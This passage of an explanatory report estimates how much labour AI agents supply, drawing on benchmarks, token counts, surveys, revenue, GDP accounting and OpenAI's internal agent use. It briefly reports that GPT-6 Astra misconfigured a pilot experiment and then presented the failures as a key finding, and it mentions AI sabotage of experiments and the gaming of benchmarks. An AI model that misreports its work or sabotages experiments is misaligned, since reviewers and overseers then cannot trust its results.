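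Scores also depend on how many tokens an evaluator lets the agent use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the success rate by almost 12 percentage points on average, although the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. The labour supplied by an extra hour of running time can therefore range from a good deal to almost none, depending on the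 kind of work.

Time horizons also depend on the token budget. METR cites an analysis in which the institute limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon. A horizon published without its token budget is hard to convert into labour per dollar, because readers cannot tell how many tokens the agent used.

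McFadyen and colleagues' method was also more generous than a workplace would be. An agent could submit up to 999 answers and succeed if any one was correct, whereas an employer who received a dozen different answers would still have to work out which one was correct. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, the agent also learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. When the agent received no feedback and the researchers counted only its first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

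### What checking costs

The simplest way to include failures in the price of AI labour is cost-of-pass, which Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025 and METR includes in its survey:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that it succeeds.

If an attempt costs $30 and succeeds 46% of the time, a correct result costs about $65 on average. A larger token budget can make each correct result more expensive. If ten times as many tokens raise the success rate from 40% to 52%, and the agent uses all of them on every attempt, the number of tokens used per correct result rises almost eightfold.

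The formula assumes that a failed attempt can be repeated with the same chance of success. But a 46% average could also mean that the agent always solves 46% of the tasks and never solves the others, in which case retrying would not help. The formula also assumes that recognising a correct result takes no effort, but most office work does take effort to check.

Suppose a task would take an employee four hours. The employee spends 15 minutes writing instructions for an agent, which works for an hour at a cost of $30. The employee then spends 45 minutes checking the result and, if it is wrong, throws it away and does the whole task by hand. If the employee's time costs $150 an hour, the $30 is worth another 12 minutes, so every attempt has an overhead of 1.2 hours. With a success probability of p,

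time with the agent = 1.2 + 4 × (1 − p) hours

net labour supplied = 4 − time with the agent = 4p − 1.2 hours.

The net labour is negative when p is below 30%. More generally, the break-even probability is the overhead divided by the length of the task.

Success rates on real work are not far above this threshold. In October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The four-hour task in the example is on the boundary between these groups. The agent saves 38 minutes at a 46% success rate and 12 minutes at 35%. Above the threshold, the saving grows much faster than the success rate. Doubling the rate from 46% to 92% almost quadruples the saving, to about two and a half hours.

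The agent still looks cheap per dollar. At a 46% success rate, each attempt replaces an average of 110 minutes of human work, or 50 minutes after subtracting the hour an employee spends instructing the agent and checking its work. That is 1.7 minutes of work per dollar spent on the agent, compared with 0.4 minutes per dollar of wages. But the employee's time is scarcer. An agent running around the clock would make 168 attempts a week, each needing an hour of human attention. That would take 4.2 full-time employees, not counting the time needed to redo failed tasks. Thirty million such agents, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models, would need 126 million full-time supervisors, which is more than the number of knowledge workers in the United States.

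The break-even point moves a long way if the assumptions change:

| What happens | Break-even p | Net labour at p = 46% |
|---|---|---|
| The employee checks every result and redoes failures from scratch | 30% | 0.64 hours |
| Automatic tests replace the employee's check | 11% | 1.39 hours |
| The employee can repair a failed attempt in three hours | 7% | 1.18 hours |
| The employee overlooks one failure in ten, and each costs 20 hours later | 50% | −0.22 hours |

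Agents are so useful for programming partly because automatic tests can often do much of the checking. Failed attempts are also less wasteful if a person can build on them. If the repair took two hours instead of three, the agent would save time even if it never succeeded on its own. Overlooked mistakes reduce the time saved. In the last row, an agent working on tasks exactly as long as its 50% time horizon supplies no net labour.

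Employers can improve these numbers by choosing which tasks to delegate. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. If these were all four-hour tasks with the overhead in the example, the company would gain by delegating the monitoring and lose by delegating the coding.

### Quality in real jobs

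OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from tasks in real occupations, uses similar accounting. According to METR's summary, its speed and cost measures combine how often a model's work beats an expert's with the time and cost of producing the work, having an expert review it and redoing it where necessary. The latest results come from GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments in fields such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor while writing 22% fewer output tokens.

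In the four-hour example, raising the success rate by 6.2 points would save about 15 minutes of human time per attempt, while cutting the $30 bill by 22% would save the equivalent of less than three minutes. Better quality is therefore worth more than cheaper tokens when people have to redo the failures. Results from GDPval-AA, a public version of the test, can't be used for this calculation because they only rate models against one another. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first with a rating of 1932, which can't be converted into working hours.

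Epoch AI judged models by the standards it applies to its own staff. It gave six models 11 tasks based on its daily work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, as Stewart describes. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work had an employee submitted it. According to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the same was true of all the work the newer models produced in the November test.

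The models scored 65%, but they may have done less than 65% of the labour, since they may have met the easier criteria. Some of their mistakes would also take a lot of work to catch. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer who read only the conclusions could easily have accepted this finding, and the error would have become one of the overlooked failures in the table above.

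Epoch AI dropped one task from the test because the models had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. Most AI labour probably enters a workplace this way, with people handing over small pieces of a job once the results need little checking, long before a model can do the whole job.

Other tests give very different success rates, largely because they set different standards. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which people with experience in each field rated AI output from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning usable without edits. By late 2025, models reached a 7 on roughly 65% of tasks. This figure is the share of tasks with usable output, whereas Epoch AI's 65% is the share of criteria met within work that was not yet usable. The MIT study found that models still fell short when the standard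 was higher than minimally sufficient.

Freelance projects are harder for AI agents. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's on projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. At a 15.8% success rate, a client who has to check everything would break even under the simple rule only if instructing, running and checking the agent cost less than about a sixth as much as doing the project by hand. A client who can tell in advance which projects suit the agent would do much better.

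### Do the test tasks resemble ordinary work?

Many benchmark tasks come with most of the preparation already done. In one example Epoch AI gives from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional tasks, the agent has to value the payments shareholders would receive if a company became a real estate investment trust. It gets the relevant documents and a spreadsheet, plus some material from unrelated projects as a distraction. An analyst at a real firm might first have to find out who has the documents and whether the client needs this calculation at all. A benchmark that leaves out these steps will overstate how much of the analyst's day an agent can replace.

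Evaluators also prefer tasks that a computer can grade, and models improve fastest on these tasks because developers can use the same automatic grading in training. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An exchange rate based on programming tasks would badly overstate the labour that agents supply on work that requires judgement.

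Having too few tasks can also be a problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally.

Records of actual work avoid some of these problems and suggest much shorter horizons. OpenAI's agents succeeded on slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, so their 50% horizon on this work was probably around two or three hours. Extrapolating from METR's earlier results gives about 20 hours for the same month. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's in-house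 horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's results predicts.

Naam's claim about the level is better supported than his claim about the trend. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The length of task they could do at a given success rate therefore seems to have more than doubled in seven months, which is compatible with METR's doubling time of 131 days. At 80% success, the standard Naam uses, progress may well have been slower. Employers who can't check everything need that higher success rate, so for them the length of task an agent completes half the time is a poor guide to how much labour it can supply.

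## How much work are deployed AI systems doing in the economy now?

Four kinds of record give a rough idea of how much AI labour the economy uses: the token counts AI companies publish, surveys asking workers what they have handed over to AI, Anthropic's estimates of the time its users save, and revenue, which shows what customers will pay. Simple calculations from these records give estimates equivalent to anywhere from about half a million to more than 400 million full-time workers, and the highest estimates are the least believable.

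### Tokens and messages

Google publishes the most regular token counts. In the summer of 2025 it reported 980 trillion tokens a month across its products. The total reached 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion) later that year, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, and PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives more than 3.2 quadrillion for May 2026. The newest figures cover only Google's APIs, the connections through which other companies' software uses its models. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Sundar Pichai put customers' direct API use at 7 billion tokens a minute. A year later, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026), it was nearly 32 billion a minute, which is about 1.4 quadrillion a month.

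Converting these totals into workers gives implausibly large numbers. Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month is about 107 trillion a day. At the rates Epoch AI used for OpenAI, that would equal 13 to 133 million workers based on METR's software tasks, or 444 million based on the speed of human thought. But Epoch AI applied those rates to the tokens OpenAI's models generate, while Google's total also includes the tokens its models read.

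Agents can process far more tokens than they write. Suppose an agent starts with 100,000 tokens of code and instructions and takes 50 steps, writing 500 tokens at each. It writes 25,000 tokens in all. But the model has to take account of the whole record so far at every step, and if each rereading counts in full, it processes about 5.6 million tokens. An agent that did the same job in 25 steps, writing 1,000 tokens at each, would write the same amount but process half as many tokens.

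Google charges $3 per million tokens that its Gemini 4 Neon model reads and $15 per million that it writes, according to NDTV Profit's *Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens*. The 100 trillion API tokens that Neon processed in about its first two weeks would have cost customers $300 million if all were read and $1.5 billion if all were written. Discounts for cached text would lower the bill, which is why EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) warns against treating the token count as a measure of revenue.

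Even within paid work, token use is a loose guide to value. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations with its model Claude to the occupations that usually do such tasks. Tasks typical of marketing managers, who earn about $80 an hour, used 2.5 times as many tokens as those of editors, who earn $37. But pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many as those of statistical assistants, who earn about a third as much as pharmacists. Personal use also made up about 35% of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products on weekdays, and just under half at weekends.

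Message counts avoid the problem of rereading, but a message can be a request for a recipe or an instruction that keeps an agent working for hours. Converting the roughly 4 billion daily messages behind Epoch AI's estimate for ChatGPT into labour therefore requires knowing what people asked for. Token counts are probably most useful for tracking growth in one company's traffic, but even there, longer reasoning and longer agent sessions can make the total grow faster than the amount of useful work.

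### What workers report

For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July about ten common knowledge-work tasks. One in five said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Respondents most often named data analysis (7.1%), reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%).

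The survey doesn't show how many hours those tasks took. Out of every 100 workers, 20 have handed a task to AI. If each handed over two hours of work a week, AI would be supplying 40 hours, the equivalent of one full-time worker. At half an hour each, it would be supplying the equivalent of a quarter of a worker, and at a full day each, four workers. Several members of a team could also report the same task, which would inflate the total. But the question leaves out work that respondents used to do themselves, which may be most of what AI does for them.

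For most tasks, AI does only part of the work. Among people who design software or computer systems, 57% use AI for that task, but only 10% have AI do all or nearly all of it. For every other task in the survey, the share who have AI do all or nearly all of the work is below 7%.

Respondents said AI saved time on 37% of tasks when it helped with part of the work, and on 53% when it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Epoch AI suggests that some of these workers may be doing more of the task or doing it better, in which case the extra time isn't a loss. Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, but only 6% with no changes. Someone still had to read nearly all of the rest closely enough to edit it, which reduces the labour saved.

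Estimates of how many people use AI at work depend on the wording of the question. In the same survey, 469 of 1,103 respondents with valid answers used AI at least partly for work, according to Epoch AI. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) describes another Ipsos poll, from June, in which about three in ten workers used it on the job at least weekly. Use was concentrated among graduates and people earning six figures. The Pew Research Center had reported roughly one in five workers in October 2025. Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled.

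Company data suggest that much of this use is light. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Adoption rates do not measure the share of labour that AI does, because they count a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as a worker who supervises agents all day.

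### Time saved in real conversations

Anthropic has tried to measure time savings using 100,000 transcripts of conversations from its free and paid Claude.ai plans. It had Claude estimate how long a professional would have needed for each task without AI, and how long the person and Claude took together. *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by roughly 80%.

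If both averages applied to every conversation, each would save 72 minutes, and the whole sample would save 120,000 hours, or 15,000 eight-hour workdays. Anthropic compared Claude's estimates for a set of software engineering tasks with people's own estimates and tracked working times, and judged Claude's accuracy promising. This check is weak evidence of accuracy on other kinds of work, such as legal advice or marketing. Claude also tended to overestimate the length of short tasks and underestimate that of long ones.

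A more serious problem is that the estimates leave out the time people spend checking and refining Claude's output. If checking took 30 minutes, for example, and the user had to redo one task in three by hand, the average saving would fall from 72 minutes to 12. There may be no saving at all if the user wouldn't have done the task without Claude.

Anthropic later tried to account for failures by having Claude rate success in one million Claude.ai conversations and one million API transcripts from November 2025, for the January 2026 edition of the Economic Index. Success rates fell as tasks became longer, so the conversations with the largest potential savings are also the most likely to fail. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cut its forecast of AI's effect on productivity roughly in half once it included failures. The savings also depend on the user's experience. In the March edition, Anthropic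 (2026) found that experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get a successful response.

Newer ways of using AI make the method harder to apply. The June edition says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use Claude, because more sessions are long-running agent tasks. When the output is a blog post or article, a typical chat or Cowork conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session in the coding agent Claude Code has a single human prompt. A transcript with one prompt contains little evidence of how much time the person spent on the job.

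Extrapolating from Claude's users to the whole economy would also require heavy reweighting by occupation. Computer and mathematical occupations account for about 30% of Claude use but only 4% of US employment. If AI saves the most time in programming, applying the average Claude user's saving to every worker would greatly overstate the total.

Researchers can also estimate what a task would cost on the open market. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic compared users' requests with freelance job postings. The estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25% over the seven months. But a freelance price includes the cost of finding a client and agreeing on the work, so it may exceed what the task would cost a company that already employs someone to do it.

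### Dividing revenue by wages

The money customers spend on AI gives an estimate that doesn't depend on transcripts or tokens. Stewart lists annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, of $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and a combined $11 billion for six leading Chinese developers. The total is $116 billion, without Google and other developers. Editors and marketing managers, at $37 and $80 an hour, are convenient examples of knowledge workers. For 2,080 paid hours a year, their wages come to about $77,000 and $166,000:

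$116 billion ÷ $77,000 ≈ 1.5 million editors

$116 billion ÷ $166,000 ≈ 0.7 million marketing managers.

If payroll taxes and benefits add 30% to the cost of employing someone, the results fall to about 1.2 million and 0.5 million.

These are the numbers of people whose wages would equal the world's spending on these companies' AI. They equal the labour supplied only if each dollar spent on AI replaces exactly one dollar of wages. When AI is much cheaper than people, the revenue method understates labour. If a company pays $5 for a report that would have cost $50 in wages, the method counts only a tenth of the work. The error can grow over time. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year, so revenue could stay flat while the amount of work rose many times over. The method can also miss work done by open-weight models, because people who run them on their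 own hardware may pay the developer nothing.

The method overstates labour when customers pay for AI that does little useful work. A bank might buy 10,000 subscriptions for a trial and find that its staff rarely use them, or run an expensive agent whose output nobody trusts. Both would count as revenue. So would the subscriptions people buy to plan holidays or write fan fiction. Adjusting for both errors gives

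workers = revenue × share spent on useful work × wages saved per useful dollar ÷ annual wage.

The wages saved must be counted after subtracting the cost of the time employees spend giving instructions and checking results. If 30% of spending buys useful work and each useful dollar saves one dollar in wages, AI supplies the labour of about 450,000 people at an editor's wage. If 80% is useful and each useful dollar saves ten, the figure is 12 million. No one has measured either factor for the whole economy, so the unadjusted figure of around one million is best treated as a starting point. The chips shipped through 2027 could match the weekly hours of 140 to 720 million employees, far more than even the 12 million estimate.

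### What national accounts record

Official statistics include spending on AI, but they don't measure how much work AI does. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces for final use. Suppose an accounting firm charges households $10 million a year for tax returns and buys $1 million of AI services from an American developer. The AI is an intermediate input, something a business uses up in making its own product. Its cost is already included in the $10 million, of which statisticians credit $1 million to the developer and $9 million to the firm.

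If the AI replaces $2 million of the firm's wages and prices stay the same, GDP is still $10 million. Income moves from employees to the developer and the firm's owners. GDP rises only if the firm produces more, or if the people it no longer employs produce something elsewhere. AI could therefore do a lot of work before GDP rises.

Economists at Goldman Sachs have argued that GDP statistics miss a large part of the AI boom because of how they treat intermediate inputs. They estimated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022 (Fortune, 2025). They based this estimate on the revenues of companies that supply AI infrastructure, so it measures investment in equipment, not the work that models do.

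Changes in quality are even harder to account for. To separate real growth from inflation, statisticians need to know how much of a change in spending reflects a change in price. If a subscription still costs $20 a month but the model behind it is far better, the customer is getting more for the same money, and statisticians have to estimate how much more. The economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey tried to do this for AI. They put US spending on AI computing power at roughly $250 billion a year and noted that each dollar buys more computation as chips improve (Conversable Economist, 2026). After adjusting for quality, they found that US AI production grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, mostly because of better algorithms (Marginal Revolution, *AI in gdp*, 2026).

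Growth of 2,000% is a 21-fold increase, so if spending doubled in the same year, the quality-adjusted price must have fallen by about 90%. The labour supplied by AI may have grown less than that. A lawyer won't necessarily want ten times as many contract summaries when they become ten times cheaper, and a better model may only improve each summary slightly. Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to build satellite accounts, which are separate tables that track AI alongside GDP. These would record the AI sector's growth much better, but they would need data on completed tasks to measure labour.

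GDP also misses most free use. If someone translates a lease with a free chatbot instead of paying a translator $100, GDP falls by $100 even though the lease still gets translated. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* argues that this uncounted output could eventually make up most economic activity. That is possible, but the fact that GDP doesn't count this output isn't evidence that there is a lot of it.

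Other recent findings about AI and GDP concern investment. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) explains how GDP statistics miss Nvidia's income. Nvidia designs chips in the United States, pays foreign contractors to make them and sells them abroad to server manufacturers, which ship finished servers to American data centres. In its example, the contractors charge $10,000 per chip, Nvidia sells it for $40,000 and the data centre pays $50,000. GDP adds $50,000 of investment and subtracts $50,000 of imports, so the net effect is zero. The $30,000 that Nvidia added should count as a US export, but the chip does not cross the US border on its way to the server manufacturer, so customs officials do not record the sale.

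The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, confirmed Epoch AI's account. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year, and that this effect could reach almost two points by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's income keeps growing at its current pace. Taiwan, where much of the manufacturing takes place, correctly leaves Nvidia's share out of its accounts, so no country's GDP includes it. The income does appear in gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of spending, but that measure has larger errors of its own. Correcting the gap would give a better figure for what Nvidia earns by designing chips, but it would not help estimate how much work the chips do once they are running.

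The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that estimates of AI investment's share of US growth in 2025 range from 92% to roughly zero, largely depending on how economists treat imported equipment. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI-related investment gave demand an outsized boost in the first three quarters of 2025 but contributed much less to GDP growth.

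Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one that had no data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that 75% of this went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. In the simulation, the boom also raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% counting the extra spending caused by the rise in AI-related share prices. This 0.3% is the effect on the level of GDP since the boom began in mid-2024, whereas Epoch AI's 0.3 points is an error in one year's growth. Furman's estimate would presumably be somewhat higher if the statistics credited Nvidia's designs to the United States.

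Furman left out any productivity gain from using AI, which is where AI labour would appear. Furman sees signs of such a gain but calls them debatable and not large. Carollo and colleagues also judge the effect on productivity small so far, and attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco productivity measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour of work grew by about 2.5%.

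This puts a loose upper limit on how much AI labour there could have been. Suppose the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States account for half of national income. AI labour equal to one million of them would raise output by roughly 0.5%, which statisticians could easily miss if it built up over several years. AI labour equal to 20 million would raise output by around 10%, which would be very hard to miss unless most of the work was free or went into things GDP doesn't count.

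## How does AI labour compare with human research and engineering labour?

Research and software engineering employ far fewer people than knowledge work as a whole, so a given amount of AI labour would be a much larger addition relative to their existing workforce. AI companies have also published more about how their own researchers and engineers use agents than about any other workforce.

### How many researchers and developers are there?

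UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018, 14% more than four years earlier. If growth continued at that rate, there would be around 11 million in 2026. The count uses the international definition of researchers as professionals who conceive or create new knowledge, which includes doctoral students but not technicians or support staff.

Counts of software developers depend even more on the definition. The research firm SlashData estimated that there were about 47 million in early 2025, of whom about 36 million were professionals and the rest students and hobbyists. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million software developer jobs in the United States in 2024. The low end of Epoch AI's capacity estimate for frontier models equals the weekly working hours of 140 million employees, about twelve times the hours of all the world's researchers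 and nearly four times those of its professional developers.

The leading AI companies employ far fewer people. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that the company had grown from about 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 in a year. Only some of those employees do research, and outsiders have to estimate how many from sources such as LinkedIn.

OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want companies to report headcount by team and seniority, excluding staff who build products on top of existing models. Any comparison with AI labour depends on which people are counted. If a research organisation has 1,000 members but only 500 of them design and run experiments, the ratio of AI agents to people is twice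 as high when only those 500 are counted.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, this equals 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human workday. When an agent starts subagents to handle parts of a task, their running time also counts towards the total. Before June, the organisation's agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked.

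The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. At the $150 an hour METR assumed for a researcher, $600 would buy four hours of human work. In OpenAI's chart, as described by Willison (2026), the figure stayed near zero through February, reached about $150 in June and climbed steeply from late July. Willison's best guess is that staff gained access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase may reflect a more expensive model rather than more work.

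The heaviest users account for much of the total. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, over ten times the median. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports a similar pattern across the company. In June, the top 1% of the company's daily users of Codex, its coding agent, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. The typical researcher may therefore run much less than 3.1 agent-workdays.

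OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of research work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. That category has since grown, as have technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of the output. Token counts are a poor measure of importance here, because a researcher can choose between two experiments in one sentence, while the code for the chosen experiment may take thousands of lines.

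Agents' success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of different lengths. These rates cover only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, and an AI system did the classifying. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so this figure does not measure how much human time the successes took.

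The best evidence that agents replace human labour at OpenAI may be that researchers ask colleagues for help less often, which saves the time colleagues would have spent answering. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they ask them instead. One team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments and now spends the time on other improvements.

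### Why 3.1 agent-workdays are not 3.1 extra researchers

The running time implies that OpenAI's agents get little supervision. With 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work, researchers could give each agent-hour an average of at most 19 minutes of attention, even if they did nothing else. The earlier four-hour example assumed a full hour of attention for each one-hour attempt. Much of the running time probably comes from subagents whose work other agents check, or from long sessions that nobody watches closely.

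Converting the running time into researchers requires the earlier net-labour calculation, expressed in eight-hour days:

extra researchers = (human hours that the useful work would have taken − human hours spent on instructions, checking and repairs) ÷ 8.

Suppose, for illustration, that agents work for 24.8 hours and produce six useful results, each of which would have taken a researcher two hours, and that the researcher spends three hours supervising. With an eight-hour workday, the agents supply (12 − 3) ÷ 8, or about 1.1 extra researchers. If two of the six results are charts that nobody would have made by hand, and each is worth only a quarter of the time it would have taken, the figure falls to 0.75. If instead the agents are faster and produce twenty useful two-hour results with the same supervision, it rises to 4.6. The agents work for the same 3.1 workdays in all three cases.

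OpenAI would need to publish at least three more numbers to allow this conversion: how many results its researchers accepted, how long people would have needed to produce them, and how much time people spent supervising. It could estimate the second by having researchers do a random sample of the tasks by hand. It would also help to know how many of the accepted results the company used, since some successful tasks may not have been worth doing.

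### What AI companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and what follows from it. About half mainly concern safety and oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. These are the most useful for measuring labour:

| Measure | What it would record | Who would report it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
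| Comparison trials | How people, AI systems and mixed teams do on the same research tasks | Companies or outside researchers | Results depend on the tasks and the participants' skill |
| Staff surveys | Speed-ups and hours saved on each kind of task | Companies, perhaps with a survey that outsiders design | People misjudge how much time AI saves |
| Time tracking | Hours spent coding, running experiments, directing agents and reviewing their work | Companies | Priorities can shift for other reasons, and software misses thinking done away from a screen |
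| Defect reviews | The share of AI-produced code and analysis with errors, and when people found them | Companies | Reviewers may be better at catching human errors than AI ones |
| Headcount | Researchers by team and seniority | Companies, or outsiders using public profiles | Companies may hire more people while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable |
| Use of computing power | The split between internal agents, experiments, training and customers | Companies, perhaps confidentially to governments | More efficient models do the same work with less computing power |
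| Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending | Companies, perhaps confidentially to governments | Prices and larger training runs can change it |

The capital share is easy to calculate but easy to misread, because a higher price of computing can raise it even if AI agents do no more of the work. A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on research staff has a capital share of 75%. If the price of computing doubled and the company bought the same amount, the share would rise to 86%.

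Companies may also have reasons to misreport. A company that fears regulation could understate how much it has automated, and outsiders would find that hard to check. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals, while independent organisations could run surveys using a common method. Even accurate figures could give little warning of a sudden speed-up in research. If agents did almost all the work but people still chose the research directions, most measures would show heavy automation even though people still limited the pace of research. Automating that last task could then speed up research a great deal while barely changing the measures.

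Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes describing AI research and development work in more detail than O\*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Economists use O\*NET to estimate which jobs AI could affect, but its tasks are too broad for AI research. For example, one task listed for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do.

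Epoch AI's version has more than 60 tasks, grouped into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Each task has a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. A rating of 3 means AI does large parts of the work, but a person directs it closely and combines the parts. Epoch AI assigned the first ratings itself and calls them quite subjective. Companies could improve them with staff surveys and usage logs. OpenAI has used the six groups to classify its agents' tokens.

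Counting automated tasks would be a bad way to measure labour. If AI took over 54 tasks from a list of 60 research tasks, 90% of the list would be automated, but researchers might still spend half their former hours on the other six. The time tracking that Chan and colleagues propose would supply the data needed to weight each task by hours. The list may also go out of date as agents change how research works. For example, agents that share their results directly may not need the summary memos that human researchers write for one another.

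### How much more do programmers produce?

Programmers' own impressions are an unreliable guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

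That result comes from tools that are now well out of date, and METR had trouble repeating the experiment. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved.

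METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They reported a median speed-up of 3 times from AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. One version asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Taken literally, the value estimates mean that AI supplies between 0.4 and one extra worker for each respondent.

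The gains reported in METR's survey are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who know the earlier trial best, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

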